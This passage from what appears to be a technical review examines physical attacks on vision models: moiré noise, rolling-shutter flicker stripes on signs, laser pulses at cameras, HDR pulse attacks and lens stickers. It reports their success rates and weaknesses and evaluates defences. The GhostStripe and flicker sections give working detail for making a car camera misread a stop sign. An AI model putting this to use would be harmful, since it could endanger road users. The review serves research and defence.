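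A noise budget on the raw image would be even harder to interpret in a real camera than in the six-stage simulation, which has no tone curve. In a real camera, a tone curve later enlarges changes to dark readings and shrinks changes to bright ones.

Even the limit on the noise is slightly uncertain. The formula in the main text caps it at ε, but the printed algorithm may not. At each step, the algorithm updates δ and then adds all of it to a raw image that already contains the noise from earlier steps. Taken literally, this means ten equal steps in the same direction would add 5.5 times ε in total. A clipping rule may prevent this, but its bounds aren't clear.

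### Results on Inception-V3

Niu and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-V3, a classifier from 2015, labelled correctly. They used "hen" as the target label for the targeted attack. Because the simulation darkens pictures, they also repeated the untargeted test after restoring each picture's original average brightness.

| ε for the raw noise | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Untargeted, brightness restored |
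|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 6 | 99.0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.8% |

Ordinary attacks do nearly as well on the model they were designed for. PGD, for example, fooled Inception-V3 on 99.0% of the pictures. The differences appeared when Niu and colleagues processed the pictures further or tested them on other networks. The comparison below covers untargeted attacks, including a momentum attack, which takes many steps and lets earlier steps influence the direction of later ones.

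| Test | Moiré Attack | PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 20 | 93.8% | 27.6% | 49.1% |
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 98.8% | 79.7% | 96.4% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 pixels | 84.8% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Transfer to ResNet-34 | 92.7% | 20.2% | 29.4% |
| Transfer to VGG-16 | 98.2% | 22.4% | 31.2% |

The Moiré Attack outperforms ordinary attacks by a large margin under heavy compression and a small one under light compression. Ordinary attacks do better under median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle one of its neighbourhood. In transfer tests on five other networks, the Moiré Attack succeeded on between 92.7% and 98.2% of pictures, while none of the ordinary attacks exceeded 31.2%.

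### Moiré or noise?

These numbers could mean that the calculated noise is unusually durable, or that the simulated photographs are so hard to recognize that the networks would have failed without it. Running the six stages without the calculated noise would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper gives no success rate for that test. Its only controls are rotation, which fooled the classifier on 12.2% of pictures, and rotation with dimming, which fooled it on 16.3%. Neither includes the subpixels or the colour filters, so neither contains any moiré.

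Several results suggest that the damage from the simulated capture causes much of the attack's effect. Such damage would probably affect many networks, survive compression and depend little on the noise budget ε, and the untargeted results fit that pattern.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Niu and colleagues added the noise after demosaicing instead of to the raw image, using a standard attack with many short steps. The table compares both versions with the same attack on ordinary files.

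| Untargeted attack | Success after JPEG at quality 20 | Success after JPEG at quality 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack on the file, no simulated capture | 28.6% | 43.1% |
| Simulated capture, noise added after demosaicing | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Simulated capture, noise added to the raw image | 93.8% | 94.9% |

At quality 20, adding the simulated capture raised the success rate by 57 percentage points, and moving the noise to the raw image added another 8 points. Demosaicing spreads each altered reading over its neighbours, which makes the noise coarser and could explain why it survived compression better.

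Damage alone can't explain the targeted results, though. A network that merely failed to recognize damaged photographs wouldn't label 97% of them as hens, so the noise clearly influences which label Inception-V3 gives. But the compression and transfer tests were all untargeted, so they don't show that an attacker could still choose the label after compression or on another network.

### Is the attack budget-free and stealthy?

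Niu and colleagues call the attack "budget-free" because more noise barely changes how the image looks. In their close-ups, the moiré looks much the same at budgets from 4 to 32, while noise from the standard attack is easy to see at 32. Their claim is plausible because a busy pattern can hide a faint one, but they judged the examples themselves and report no study with other observers.

The comparison also covers only the noise, not whether people would find the whole picture suspicious. On that question, the paper argues that people consider moiré normal in photographs of screens. It prints its images beside two physical attacks that look less natural, and includes phone photographs of two monitors to show that real ones come out dark too. This is a reasonable case for a picture presented as a photograph of a screen, but ripples would look odd across a stop sign on a metal post, which has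 no subpixels. No one checked whether people would still give the altered pictures their original labels. That evidence would be useful because Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks, and all of them failed when people rated the images.

Large calculated noise wouldn't necessarily pass for sensor noise either. For the sensor assumed in the earlier shot-noise calculation, a mid-grey reading typically varies by about 1.2 levels out of 255. A change of 4 levels is more than three times that, and a change of 32 is about 27 times. A noisier sensor would hide more, but software examining the raw image might detect noise this strong even if a viewer didn't.

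How practical the attack is depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can submit image files could run the simulation and pass the result off as a photograph of a screen, but an attacker who controls only the screen can't control the noise in another person's camera. Niu and colleagues concede that sensor noise is "uncontrollable in a sense", which may make a targeted attack difficult in practice. They motivate the work with a self-driving car passing a digital sign, but don't test that case. An attacker could try to design the displayed picture so that the camera's moiré added the rest of the perturbation, but the bands would keep changing as the car approached.

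### Deepfake detectors and filmed screens

Better evidence about real moiré comes from research on deepfake detectors, which try to tell manipulated videos of people from genuine ones. People often film a screen with a phone to share what's on it. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) describes a deepfake of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law, which someone filmed from a television and posted on X with the moiré clearly visible.

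Tariq and colleagues took 401 real and 401 fake videos from five public collections, played each one on four screens, and filmed it with two phones, with the room lights on and off. They ran 15 existing detectors on the resulting 12,832 recordings and scored each detector by AUC, where 50 means guessing and 100 means the detector rates every fake as more suspicious than every real video.

Filming lowered the score by 10.7 points on average and by 25.4 at most. The table includes two of the detectors: CCViT, which had the highest score on the original videos, and FTCN, whose score fell far more.

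| Screen | Average fall, 15 detectors | CCViT (95.0 on the originals) | FTCN (90.2 on the originals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG | 11.6 | 81.9 | 65.9 |
| BenQ | 11.4 | 83.7 | 65.3 |
| Samsung | 10.2 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| Lenovo | 8.0 | 86.4 | 70.6 |

The drop in scores also varied by phone, averaging 9.5 points with an iPhone 13 and 12.0 with a Samsung S22 Plus. Nobody had added noise calculated to fool the detectors, so these drops came from playing the videos on a screen and filming them.

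It is less clear that moiré caused the falls. The LG and BenQ screens produced the most visible patterns and the largest falls, as expected if moiré were the cause. But only four screens were tested, and filming also changes a video's sharpness, colour and exposure.

Tariq and colleagues also tested three detectors on videos with simulated moiré, made by scaling, resampling and rotating the images as in the Moiré Attack. They don't mention adding calculated noise, so this test is close to the control missing from the 2021 paper, though for a different task. MAT's score fell from 76.8 to 55.4, while CADDM's rose from 73.0 to 86.8 and Rossler C23's from 78.1 to 83.1.

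Under heavy compression, CADDM and Rossler C23 classified about 99% of the filmed videos correctly, but only 80.1% and 87.5% of the originals, respectively. Tariq and colleagues conclude that compression worsens the harm from moiré, which doesn't fit these two detectors. The results show that filming a screen can severely disrupt a detector, but not that moiré always makes detection harder.

### Removing the pattern, or training with it

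Niu and colleagues tested four neural networks that remove moiré as defences against the untargeted Moiré Attack. At ε = 4, the attack still succeeded on between 97.4% and 100% of pictures, even where less moiré was visible. They conclude that moiré is hard to remove. But the networks weren't designed to undo the calculated noise, and they can't restore detail that the simulated capture has destroyed, so the test doesn't show whether the remaining moiré, the noise or the lost detail kept the attack working.

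Moiré lowered deepfake detectors' scores by 10.1 points on average in this test, and removing it increased the loss to 14.7 points. The videos looked cleaner to a person after removal, but Tariq and colleagues explain that the removal networks also erased faint traces of manipulation that the detectors rely on.

*Improving Complex Moiré Removal with Generative Supervision* (2026) reports that moiré-removal networks work well only on patterns like those in their training data, and have particular trouble with large, multicoloured bands. *Dual-Scale Condition-Shift Editing for Robust Real-World Image Demoiréing* (2026) introduces a test set of 130 everyday photographs of screens. These have no clean reference images, so the test uses scores for appearance and leftover moiré, together with people's preferences. Good results on all three wouldn't show that a classifier could label the cleaned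 picture correctly.

Training a model on moiré may work better. After further training, MAT's accuracy on lightly compressed filmed videos rose from 66.1% to 91.8%. All the filmed videos came from the same four screens and two phones, so the gain may be smaller with other devices.

Such training doesn't necessarily protect a model against calculated noise. In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) mixed artificial moiré patterns into the training pictures of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its error rate fell from 26.4% to 9.4% on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures, but it fell only from 91.3% to 84.2% on adversarial ones. They didn't test photographs of screens.

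### Vision-language models reading screens

Recent vision-language models cope with photographed screens better than the deepfake detectors did, at least when reading documents. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, displayed 1,355 document pages on five kinds of screen, from office monitors to phones, and photographed them by hand. They deliberately kept photographs with moiré. They also printed the pages and photographed the printouts under difficult conditions, such as poor or uneven lighting. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5*, report scores for the original files. Each score, out of 100, combines accuracy on text, formulas and tables.

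| Model | Original files | Photographed screens | Paper in difficult lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 90.3 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 87.0 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.9 | 82.5 | 89.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.2 |

GPT-5.2 lost almost nine points on photographs of screens, Gemini-3 Pro lost fewer than two, and Qwen3-VL lost none. GPT-5.2 also lost more than four points on photographs of paper in difficult lighting, and it scored 75.0 on photographs of tilted paper, lower than on the screens. Much of its loss on screens may therefore come from hand-held photography in general.

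PaddleOCR-VL lost far more on screens than on badly lit paper, while its successor lost only slightly more. The successor's training data for formulas included simulated moiré, which may have helped, though much else changed between the two versions. (Baidu, which makes both models, also built the benchmark.)

Printed characters are large and high-contrast, so they usually stay readable when moiré ripples across the page, but deepfake detectors often depend on faint traces that moiré or its removal can erase. This difference between the tasks may explain more of the gap in results than the difference between the models. None of the document tests included an attacker, so they don't show how well these models would resist noise designed to exploit moiré.

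Photographing the same pictures on a screen and on paper, under the same conditions, would isolate the screen's effect. Two existing collections nearly allow this comparison. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed 2,000 pictures on a screen under many combinations of light and camera settings, producing 202,000 photographs. Some lost so much detail that no model could be expected to recognize them. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a later collection uses prints instead, but it has six lighting conditions rather than two. Comparing the collections would therefore mix the effect of the screen with that of the lighting.

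Even a well-matched comparison would measure more than moiré, because a screen's light can also vary over time. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) addresses photographs that contain both moiré and flicker bands, which come from the timing of the screen's light and the camera's exposure.

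## Flickering light and cameras that read row by row

A camera with a rolling shutter records the top of a picture slightly before the bottom. If the light changes in between, the rows are exposed differently and the picture has horizontal stripes. This often happens by accident under dimmed LED lamps. An attacker who controls a lamp can choose the stripes by changing how it flickers, without touching the object, the camera or the image file.

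### How flicker becomes stripes

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, derived an equation for a picture taken under such a lamp. Let α be the strength of the steady background light and β the full strength of the lamp. At time *t* the lamp shines at a fraction *f*(*t*) of its full strength, between 0 and 1. Row *y* starts collecting light at time *t*ᵧ and goes on for the exposure time *t*ₑ. The pixel in column *x* of that row adds up everything it receives:

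$$i(x,y) = \rho\, l(x,y) \int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_e} \big(\alpha + \beta f(t)\big)\, dt.$$

Here *l* describes how much light that part of the scene reflects, and ρ is the sensor's sensitivity. The background light is constant, so the integral splits into two parts:

$$i(x,y) = I_{\text{amb}}(x,y) + I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\, g(y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y + u)\, du.$$

*I*_amb is the picture under the background light alone, and *I*_sig is the picture under the lamp alone at full strength. The factor *g*(*y*) is the lamp's average output while row *y* was collecting light, where *u* is the time since that row started. It depends on the row but not on the column, so the lamp can brighten a whole row but can't treat its left and right ends differently. (A lamp with red, green and blue elements has a separate *f* for each colour, which makes coloured stripes possible.)

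On the phone that Sayles and colleagues used, each row starts about 10 microseconds after the one above it, and a picture has 3,024 rows. Suppose a lamp is on for one millisecond and off for the next. Each cycle lasts two milliseconds and covers 200 rows, so the picture has about 15 bright stripes. Their strength depends on the exposure.

| Exposure | Rows collecting light at once | Lowest *g* | Highest *g* |
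|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s (0.5 ms) | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/750 s (1.33 ms) | 133 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/500 s (2 ms) | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 1/2000 s, some rows collect light only while the lamp is on and others only while it is off. At 1/500 s, every row collects light for exactly one full cycle, so the stripes vanish. An exposure of 3 ms covers one and a half cycles, so faint stripes return, with *g* between 0.33 and 0.67. Longer exposures average over more cycles, which makes the stripes increasingly faint. Slower flicker would still produce stripes at a longer exposure, but they would be wider and fewer.

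### A coffee mug labelled as perfume

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, had already used flicker stripes against a face recognition model. They put striped pictures with false labels into its training data, so that the same flicker later triggered a false answer. Sayles and colleagues left the training alone. They had full access to ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, and looked for the lamp signal *f* that minimizes

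$$\mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\Big[J\big(M(C(T(I_{\text{amb}}) + T(I_{\text{sig}})\, g(y+\delta))),\, k\big)\Big].$$

*J* measures how far the output of the model *M* is from the label *k* that the attacker wants. *T* is a random change of viewpoint or lighting, and *C* simulates errors in how the lamp produces colours and the camera records them. This method adds the offset δ to the expectation over transformation of Athalye and colleagues. The attacker doesn't know when the camera will start a picture, and a different start time moves the stripes up or down, so the signal has to work at every offset.

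Stripes can't make a classifier output every label, so Sayles and colleagues first ran a short untargeted attack on each object. They picked targets from the labels the classifier drifted towards, leaving out near-synonyms such as "cup" for a mug. Even then, success in simulation varied widely. A coffee mug was classified as perfume 99% of the time but as a pill bottle only 23% of the time, and a soccer ball was classified as a thimble only 10% of the time.

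In the physical tests, the lamp lit a real coffee mug and the phone photographed it from different directions and distances. At an exposure of 1/2000 s, the classifier labeled 84% of 167 pictures "perfume". At 1/750 s, with a signal designed for that exposure, it gave 72% of 194 pictures the same label. It recognized the mug in every picture taken without the attack. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s, as expected from the equation, and weakened as background light made up more of the total.

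These two limits conflict. The attack works best in a dim room, where the lamp supplies most of the light, but a camera on automatic exposure normally uses a longer exposure there. Sayles and colleagues set the exposure themselves. They expect the attack to suit low light or controlled indoor lighting, and the 84% shows how well it can work in those conditions with a suitable exposure setting.

### The lamp's strength in place of epsilon

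The objective has no noise budget. Sayles and colleagues say they don't need one because their changes are "invisible to human eyes by design". The lamp limits the change, since its brightness can only range from off to full strength.

In the simulations, chosen to match the physical set-up, the average pixel value is 85 with the lamp off and 160 with it fully on. The lamp can therefore add about 75 levels to an average pixel, more than nine times a budget of 8.

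That figure uses the unlit scene as the reference. Someone could reasonably object that the person in the room sees a lit mug, so the fair reference is a photograph under a steady lamp of the same average brightness. Suppose the lamp's average output is half its maximum. With the gamma of 2.2 that the simulation uses, the steady picture has an average value of about

$$\left(\frac{85^{2.2} + 160^{2.2}}{2}\right)^{1/2.2} \approx 129.$$

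Rows with the lamp off are then 44 levels too dark, and rows with it fully on are 31 levels too bright. With either reference, the picture is far outside the usual norm ball. Even the half-strength stripes at 1/750 s in the example above would range from about level 110 to level 146.

### Can people see the flicker?

The claim of invisibility rests on speed. Sayles and colleagues hold each brightness value for 120 microseconds, so the lamp can change more than 8,000 times a second. But they also make the whole signal repeat, with a period equal to the time the camera takes to capture a picture. At 1/2000 s that is

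$$3{,}024 \times 0.01 \text{ ms} + 0.5 \text{ ms} \approx 30.7 \text{ ms},$$

or about 33 repeats a second. If the lamp is brighter on average in one part of the cycle than in another, the light in the room also rises and falls 33 times a second.

People can see flicker at that rate. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 adults aged 18 to 35, who looked down a dark tube at a small white LED flashing fully on and off. In the most precise of three tests, the highest rate at which a participant reliably saw flashing ranged from 34 to 61 flashes a second, with a mean of about 50. Every participant's threshold in that test was above 33. (In a quicker test, where participants raised the rate until the light looked steady, two people stopped at 20 and 21.)

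Other sources give different limits, all above 33 flashes a second. The review *Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* (Mankowska, Marcinkowska and colleagues, 2021) gives 50 to 90. *Critical flicker fusion frequency: confounders and caveats* (2025) gives 35 to 40 as typical for normal adults and attributes the disagreement largely to differences in equipment and method.

The comparison with a lamp switching fully on and off 33 times a second isn't exact, because most of the attack signal's variation is much faster and the eye averages it out. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* (2022) lists other factors that affect visibility, including how much the light varies, its brightness, colour and size, where it falls on the retina, and the background light.

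If the lamp averages 60% of full strength over the first half of the cycle and 40% over the second, this slow variation makes the total light swing about 12% above and below its mean, 33 times a second, at the simulation's brightness levels. Whether a person would notice depends on the conditions just listed. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (2026) reports that people can see very slight variation near 16 cycles a second, but the rate here is about twice that. The objective doesn't limit this slow variation, so some signals may flicker visibly and others may not.

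Flicker too fast to be seen as flicker can still produce visible artefacts. When the eyes jump, a rapidly pulsing light leaves a row of separate images on the retina, called a phantom array. The eye's movement spreads the pulses across the retina, much as a camera's row-by-row reading spreads them across the image as stripes. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, found that people saw artefacts at over 500 Hz when a display contained fine edges.

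The paper by Sayles and colleagues and its appendices report no test with observers. The paper's opening figure shows the mug evenly lit, as a person would see it, but this is an illustration. The attack was designed to be invisible, but the paper does not show that it is.

The claim also applies only to people in the room, who have no reason to find a lamp odd if it looks steady. Someone viewing the photograph might blame the bands on the lighting, since LED lamps often cause plain bands by accident, but bands in several colours are less familiar.

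### Keeping the stripes on a moving sign

A car's camera takes many pictures of a sign, and stripes designed for a single picture shift from one picture to the next. Suppose the signal repeats every 30.7 ms but the camera starts a new picture every 33.3 ms. Each picture then starts 2.6 ms later in the signal's cycle than the last, which would shift the stripes by about 260 rows on the phone described above. The sign also grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches.

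*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called GhostStripe. A flickering lamp near the sign produces stripes across it in the camera's picture, and a tracker measures the car's distance so the system can estimate which rows the sign will occupy. One version, GhostStripe1, matches the rate at which the flicker pattern repeats to the camera's frame rate. This holds the stripes still, but the attacker can't choose their height and so can't choose which wrong label the sign gets. GhostStripe2 also uses a sensor on the camera's power cable to detect when each picture begins. This lets the attacker choose the label, but someone has to fit the sensor to the car.

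In both versions, the attacker must know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and how it sets its exposure in different light. The attacker also needs the recognition model, or at least a copy to run.

Guo and colleagues drove a car past a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. They used the default camera from the hardware reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, but trained the sign classifier themselves. For comparison, they tried random coloured stripes and a signal like that of Sayles and colleagues, which works at any offset but isn't timed to the camera. The table gives average results, and the attacks that used the model had full access to it.

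| Light on the sign | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the target label or, if there was no target, the commonest wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Designed stripes, no timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The random stripes, a valuable control, greatly changed the picture but rarely changed its label, so this classifier was fooled by the design of the attack's stripes and not by the damage they did to the picture. The Moiré Attack of Niu and colleagues had no equivalent test.

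In the best runs, the car misclassified the sign the same way in over 94% of frames with GhostStripe1 and 97% with GhostStripe2. Consistency matters because a car might treat rapidly changing classifications as a fault. Results depended on the sign. Against a stationary camera, GhostStripe1 caused errors on a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had full access to the model and in none without it, probably because of the sign's distinctive triangular shape.

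Exposure time limited this attack too. In a scale model of the road, GhostStripe2 produced its target label at all distances when the exposure was 1/750 s or shorter. At 1/500 s it worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, where the sign covered more rows, and at 1/250 s it always failed. Guo and colleagues argue that this hardly protects cars, because a moving camera usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 s to avoid motion blur. Daylight also calls for short exposures, so the limit is less of an obstacle here than it was for the coffee mug. But daylight weakens the lamp's effect, and they suggest that an attacker may have to avoid direct sun on the sign.

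GhostStripe's flicker may also be visible to people. Its signal repeats at the frame rate, 30 times a second on this camera, while Guo and colleagues cite 50 to 90 times a second as the limit of human sight. For GhostStripe1, they suggest filling the rest of each frame with more of the signal, partly to avoid "noticeable on-off flickering at the frame rate".

GhostStripe2, as Guo and colleagues describe it, uses the lamp only while the camera is reading the rows that contain the sign. If the sign spans 150 rows, which start 0.03 ms apart and collect light for 1 ms each, the lamp is needed for about 5.5 ms out of every 33.3 ms. If it stayed dark the rest of the time, it would flash 30 times a second, which is below every threshold in Haarlem and colleagues' most precise test. Daylight on the sign would make the flashing fainter. Guo and colleagues say that a study should ask people how suspicious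 they find signs with ordinary lighting, malicious flicker and stickers, but they did not run one.

### Light aimed at the camera

Lighting an object takes a lot of light, most of which never reaches the lens. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, pointed a pulsed laser at the camera instead. A pulse affects every row that is collecting light at the time, so if the pulse lasts *t*ₒₙ and the rows start *t*ᵣ apart, the stripe covers roughly

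$$N \approx \frac{t_e + t_{on}}{t_r}$$

rows. On one surveillance camera they tested, the rows start 18.5 microseconds apart. With an exposure of 200 microseconds, a pulse of 100 microseconds would affect about 16 rows. With an exposure of 1,000 microseconds, the same pulse would affect about 59.

The attack produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras tested, from cheap home models to a smartphone. It couldn't produce them on a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the camera, though knowing its frame rate, number of rows and exposure helps him predict the width of the stripes. Without a view of the video, he can't choose where they fall or aim them at a particular object.

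Köhler and colleagues recorded real stripes in near darkness and added them by software to driving and surveillance videos, making about seven million altered frames. They then counted the objects that a detector found in each clean frame but missed in the altered one. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same area. At the exposure their camera set automatically on a cloudy day, the narrow stripes hid 82% of objects from SSD, a fast detector, and 51% from Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate one.

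Adding the stripes afterwards leaves out the camera's own reactions, such as automatic exposure and focus. Köhler and colleagues say they mostly didn't see these reactions, but can't rule them out. All the stripes fell at random, so there is no separate test with random or badly placed stripes for comparison. The attack works by covering parts of the image, so it is closer to damage than to a crafted adversarial change.

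They call the attack stealthy, but in a different sense from Sayles and colleagues. They test whether software watching for sudden changes would raise an alarm, using three measures of image similarity to compare consecutive frames. In one comparison, with the threshold set to give no false alarms, the software detected every attempt to blind the camera with steady light but only 6.55% of the striped frames. A person watching the video would easily notice the stripes, and a person near the camera might well see the laser.

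Software that looks for stripes does far better. Köhler and colleagues added a small classifier to the early layers of existing detectors and trained it to recognize striped frames. The classifier was right on at least 98.8% of test frames and added almost no computing time. All its examples came from one camera, so its accuracy on other cameras is unknown.

Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, tried to hide the light itself. Their method relies on brightness and not only on speed. The eye averages a rapid series of pulses, so a source that is on for a fraction *d* of the time looks about as bright as a steady one of strength

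$$I_{\text{eye}} = d \times I_{\text{source}}.$$

A very short, intense pulse can overload the rows that are collecting light when it arrives. In the main experiment, the source was on about 0.012% of the time, so its average strength was roughly 1/8,300 of its peak. A classifier mislabeled a coffee mug in 85% of 254 trials. The attacker needed full access to the model and had to know how many rows each pulse would affect, but didn't need to synchronize the pulses with the camera.

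Stein and Stern calculated where the light source would be invisible, using a model of how the eye scatters light and how much contrast it needs to notice a small source. For the 0.012% case, they conclude that people more than 5 degrees from the camera's line of sight wouldn't see the source. Longer pulses raised the success rate to about 98% but widened the angle to 15 degrees.

This argument is more careful than one based on speed alone, because it distinguishes people who would see the light from those who wouldn't. But it is still a calculation that no observers checked. The experiment also took place in the dark, where a faint source has little other light to compete with, so the 85% figure and the claim of invisibility rest on separate evidence.

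### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several pictures taken in quick succession. Short exposures keep detail in bright areas, and long ones keep detail in shadows. The merging software is designed for light that stays the same across all the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, attacked that assumption with pulsed light aimed at the camera. In a made-up example, part of a scene sends a pixel 2 units of light per millisecond, and the camera uses exposures of 1, 8 and 32 ms. The readings are 2, 16 and 64, and dividing each by its exposure time gives 2 every time. If a pulse adds 96 units to the longest exposure only, that reading becomes 160, or 5 per millisecond. Depending on how the software reconciles two values of 2 with one of 5, the merged picture may come out too bright or even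 too dark.

The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera and must know or guess that it merges successive exposures. He doesn't need to know the merging method or the exposure times, or to synchronize exactly with the camera. The nominal rate was 120 pulses a second, because that is a whole multiple of several common frame rates.

Domeke and colleagues tested eight devices. On seven of them, they compared the attack with steady light of matched brightness and with light that flashed at random rates. The clearest result came from a home security camera, the Wyze Battery Cam Pro.

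| Light on the Wyze camera | Median brightness of the picture (0–255) | Trials in which the camera reacted as if it were too dark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | – |
| Steady | 68.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Flashing at random rates | 81.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Attack pulses | 9.0 | 10 of 10 |

Pulsing light at the camera made its picture slightly darker than shining no light at it, but only when the pulses came at a regular rate, which ordinary glare can't explain.

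The other devices behaved differently. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, but the median frame was more than three times as bright. Two cameras mostly produced brighter frames. A camera that wasn't merging exposures was also affected, with 27% to 30% of its frames at least 50% darker than in the comparisons, though few were 80% darker. Some of the effect must therefore come from other parts of the camera. Manufacturers keep their merging software secret, so Domeke and colleagues could only observe the final pictures.

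Background light sharply weakened the attack. On the iPhone, the median brightness changed by about 60 levels in a dark room, more than seven times a budget of 8. In dim light of 27 lux, it changed by only 6 levels, which would be within that budget.

They also tested a driver-assistance device in a parked car, with the light 3 metres in front of it. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and the display stopped showing the path as either clear or blocked. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead. The test doesn't show which part of the system failed or how a moving car would have behaved.

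Most people probably wouldn't see the light flicker at 120 pulses a second. They could still see a bright light pointed at a camera from a few metres away, and the experiments don't test whether anyone would find that suspicious.

### What a different shutter or exposure changes

A global shutter gives every row the same *t*ᵧ in the image equation, so *g* is the same throughout the picture. Flicker can make one picture brighter than the next, but it can't produce stripes. Light aimed at the lens still reaches the sensor, and Köhler and colleagues point out that their attack becomes an ordinary attempt to blind the camera. A global shutter also costs more, especially for cameras already in use.

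A global shutter wouldn't necessarily help a camera that merges exposures. Each exposure would be free of stripes, but the pulses could still reach some exposures and miss others. Some newer sensors avoid this weakness by capturing bright and dark detail at the same time, and Domeke and colleagues exclude those sensors from their attack.

Longer exposures also have mixed effects, as the table shows. Entries marked with an asterisk follow from how the attack works, but none of these studies tested them.

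| Attack | Where the light goes | Global shutter | Longer exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayles and colleagues | Onto the object | Removes the stripes* | Blurs the stripes, and the attack fails beyond 1/250 s |
| GhostStripe | Onto the sign | Removes the stripes* | Blurs the stripes, and the targeted version fails at 1/250 s |
| Köhler and colleagues | Into the camera | Removes the stripes but not the glare | Widens the stripes |
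| Stein and Stern | Into the camera | Removes the stripes but not the glare* | Lets each pulse reach more rows* |
| Domeke and colleagues | Into the camera | Little help if the camera still merges successive exposures* | Gives pulses more chance to reach the long exposures* |

Lengthening the exposure to blur GhostStripe's stripes also increases motion blur and makes it easier for a laser pulse to cover a large part of the picture.

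Guo and colleagues suggest reading the rows in a shuffled order, which would scatter a designed pattern across the picture. This seems promising because random stripes almost never changed the label in their control experiment, but they didn't test a shuffled camera. They also suggest comparing several cameras, because a signal timed for one usually won't work on another. Köhler and colleagues add that the system would still have to determine which camera is unreliable.

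Domeke and colleagues built a filter for merged exposures that compares the brightness of each exposure with its expected value and drops one that doesn't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, the filter found every altered exposure and never rejected a clean one, cutting the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, they altered only the longest of the three exposures in each scene. The filter could also discard a good exposure if the light changed harmlessly between exposures, such as when a lamp came on.

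## Interference at the lens, in the electronics and in image processing

A flickering lamp changes the light before the camera records it. An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself, without changing the light or the stop sign. They can put something on the lens, send a signal into the electronics or exploit how the processor turns raw readings into a picture.

### Dots on the lens

For *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter covered a lens with a transparent sheet carrying a few small printed dots. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so the picture shows a faint, blurred spot of colour instead of a sharp dot. They describe the spot as a blend of the dot's colour γ and the original pixel value *x*:

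$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\gamma, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s^2}{r^2}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here *s* is the distance from the centre of the dot, *r* is the dot's radius, α_max is its strength at the centre and β controls how sharply it fades. One illustration in the paper uses an α_max of 0.3 and a β of 1. With those settings, a dot with a colour value of 50 lowers a pixel value of 200 by 45 levels at the centre and by about 17 at distance *r*. The same dot has no effect on a pixel whose value is already 50. How much a sticker changes the image depends on where the camera is pointing, so the sticker has no single ε.

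If software chooses all the settings freely, it finds dots that work well but can't be printed. One such pattern made a classifier label 83% of street signs "projector", but its spots were too opaque and too bright for a transparent sticker. Li, Schmidt and Kolter therefore started from real dots. They kept a camera still, photographed a scene with and without a printed dot, and adjusted the formula until its output matched the photograph with the dot as closely as possible. After repeating this for 50 dots of different colours, they fixed the radius, strength and fading at the values that fitted best, and kept ten colours.

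That left only the position and colour of each dot to choose. With 45 × 45 possible positions and ten colours, each dot had 20,250 options. The software tried them all for one dot, kept the best and moved on to the next, then refined the positions using gradients. Since a sticker can't change from picture to picture, the software searched for a pattern that worked across 1,000 photographs of the same kind of object.

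They then filmed real objects through stickers with six dots, from various angles and distances, and ran ResNet-50 on 1,000 frames per sticker.

| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Frames with that label | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
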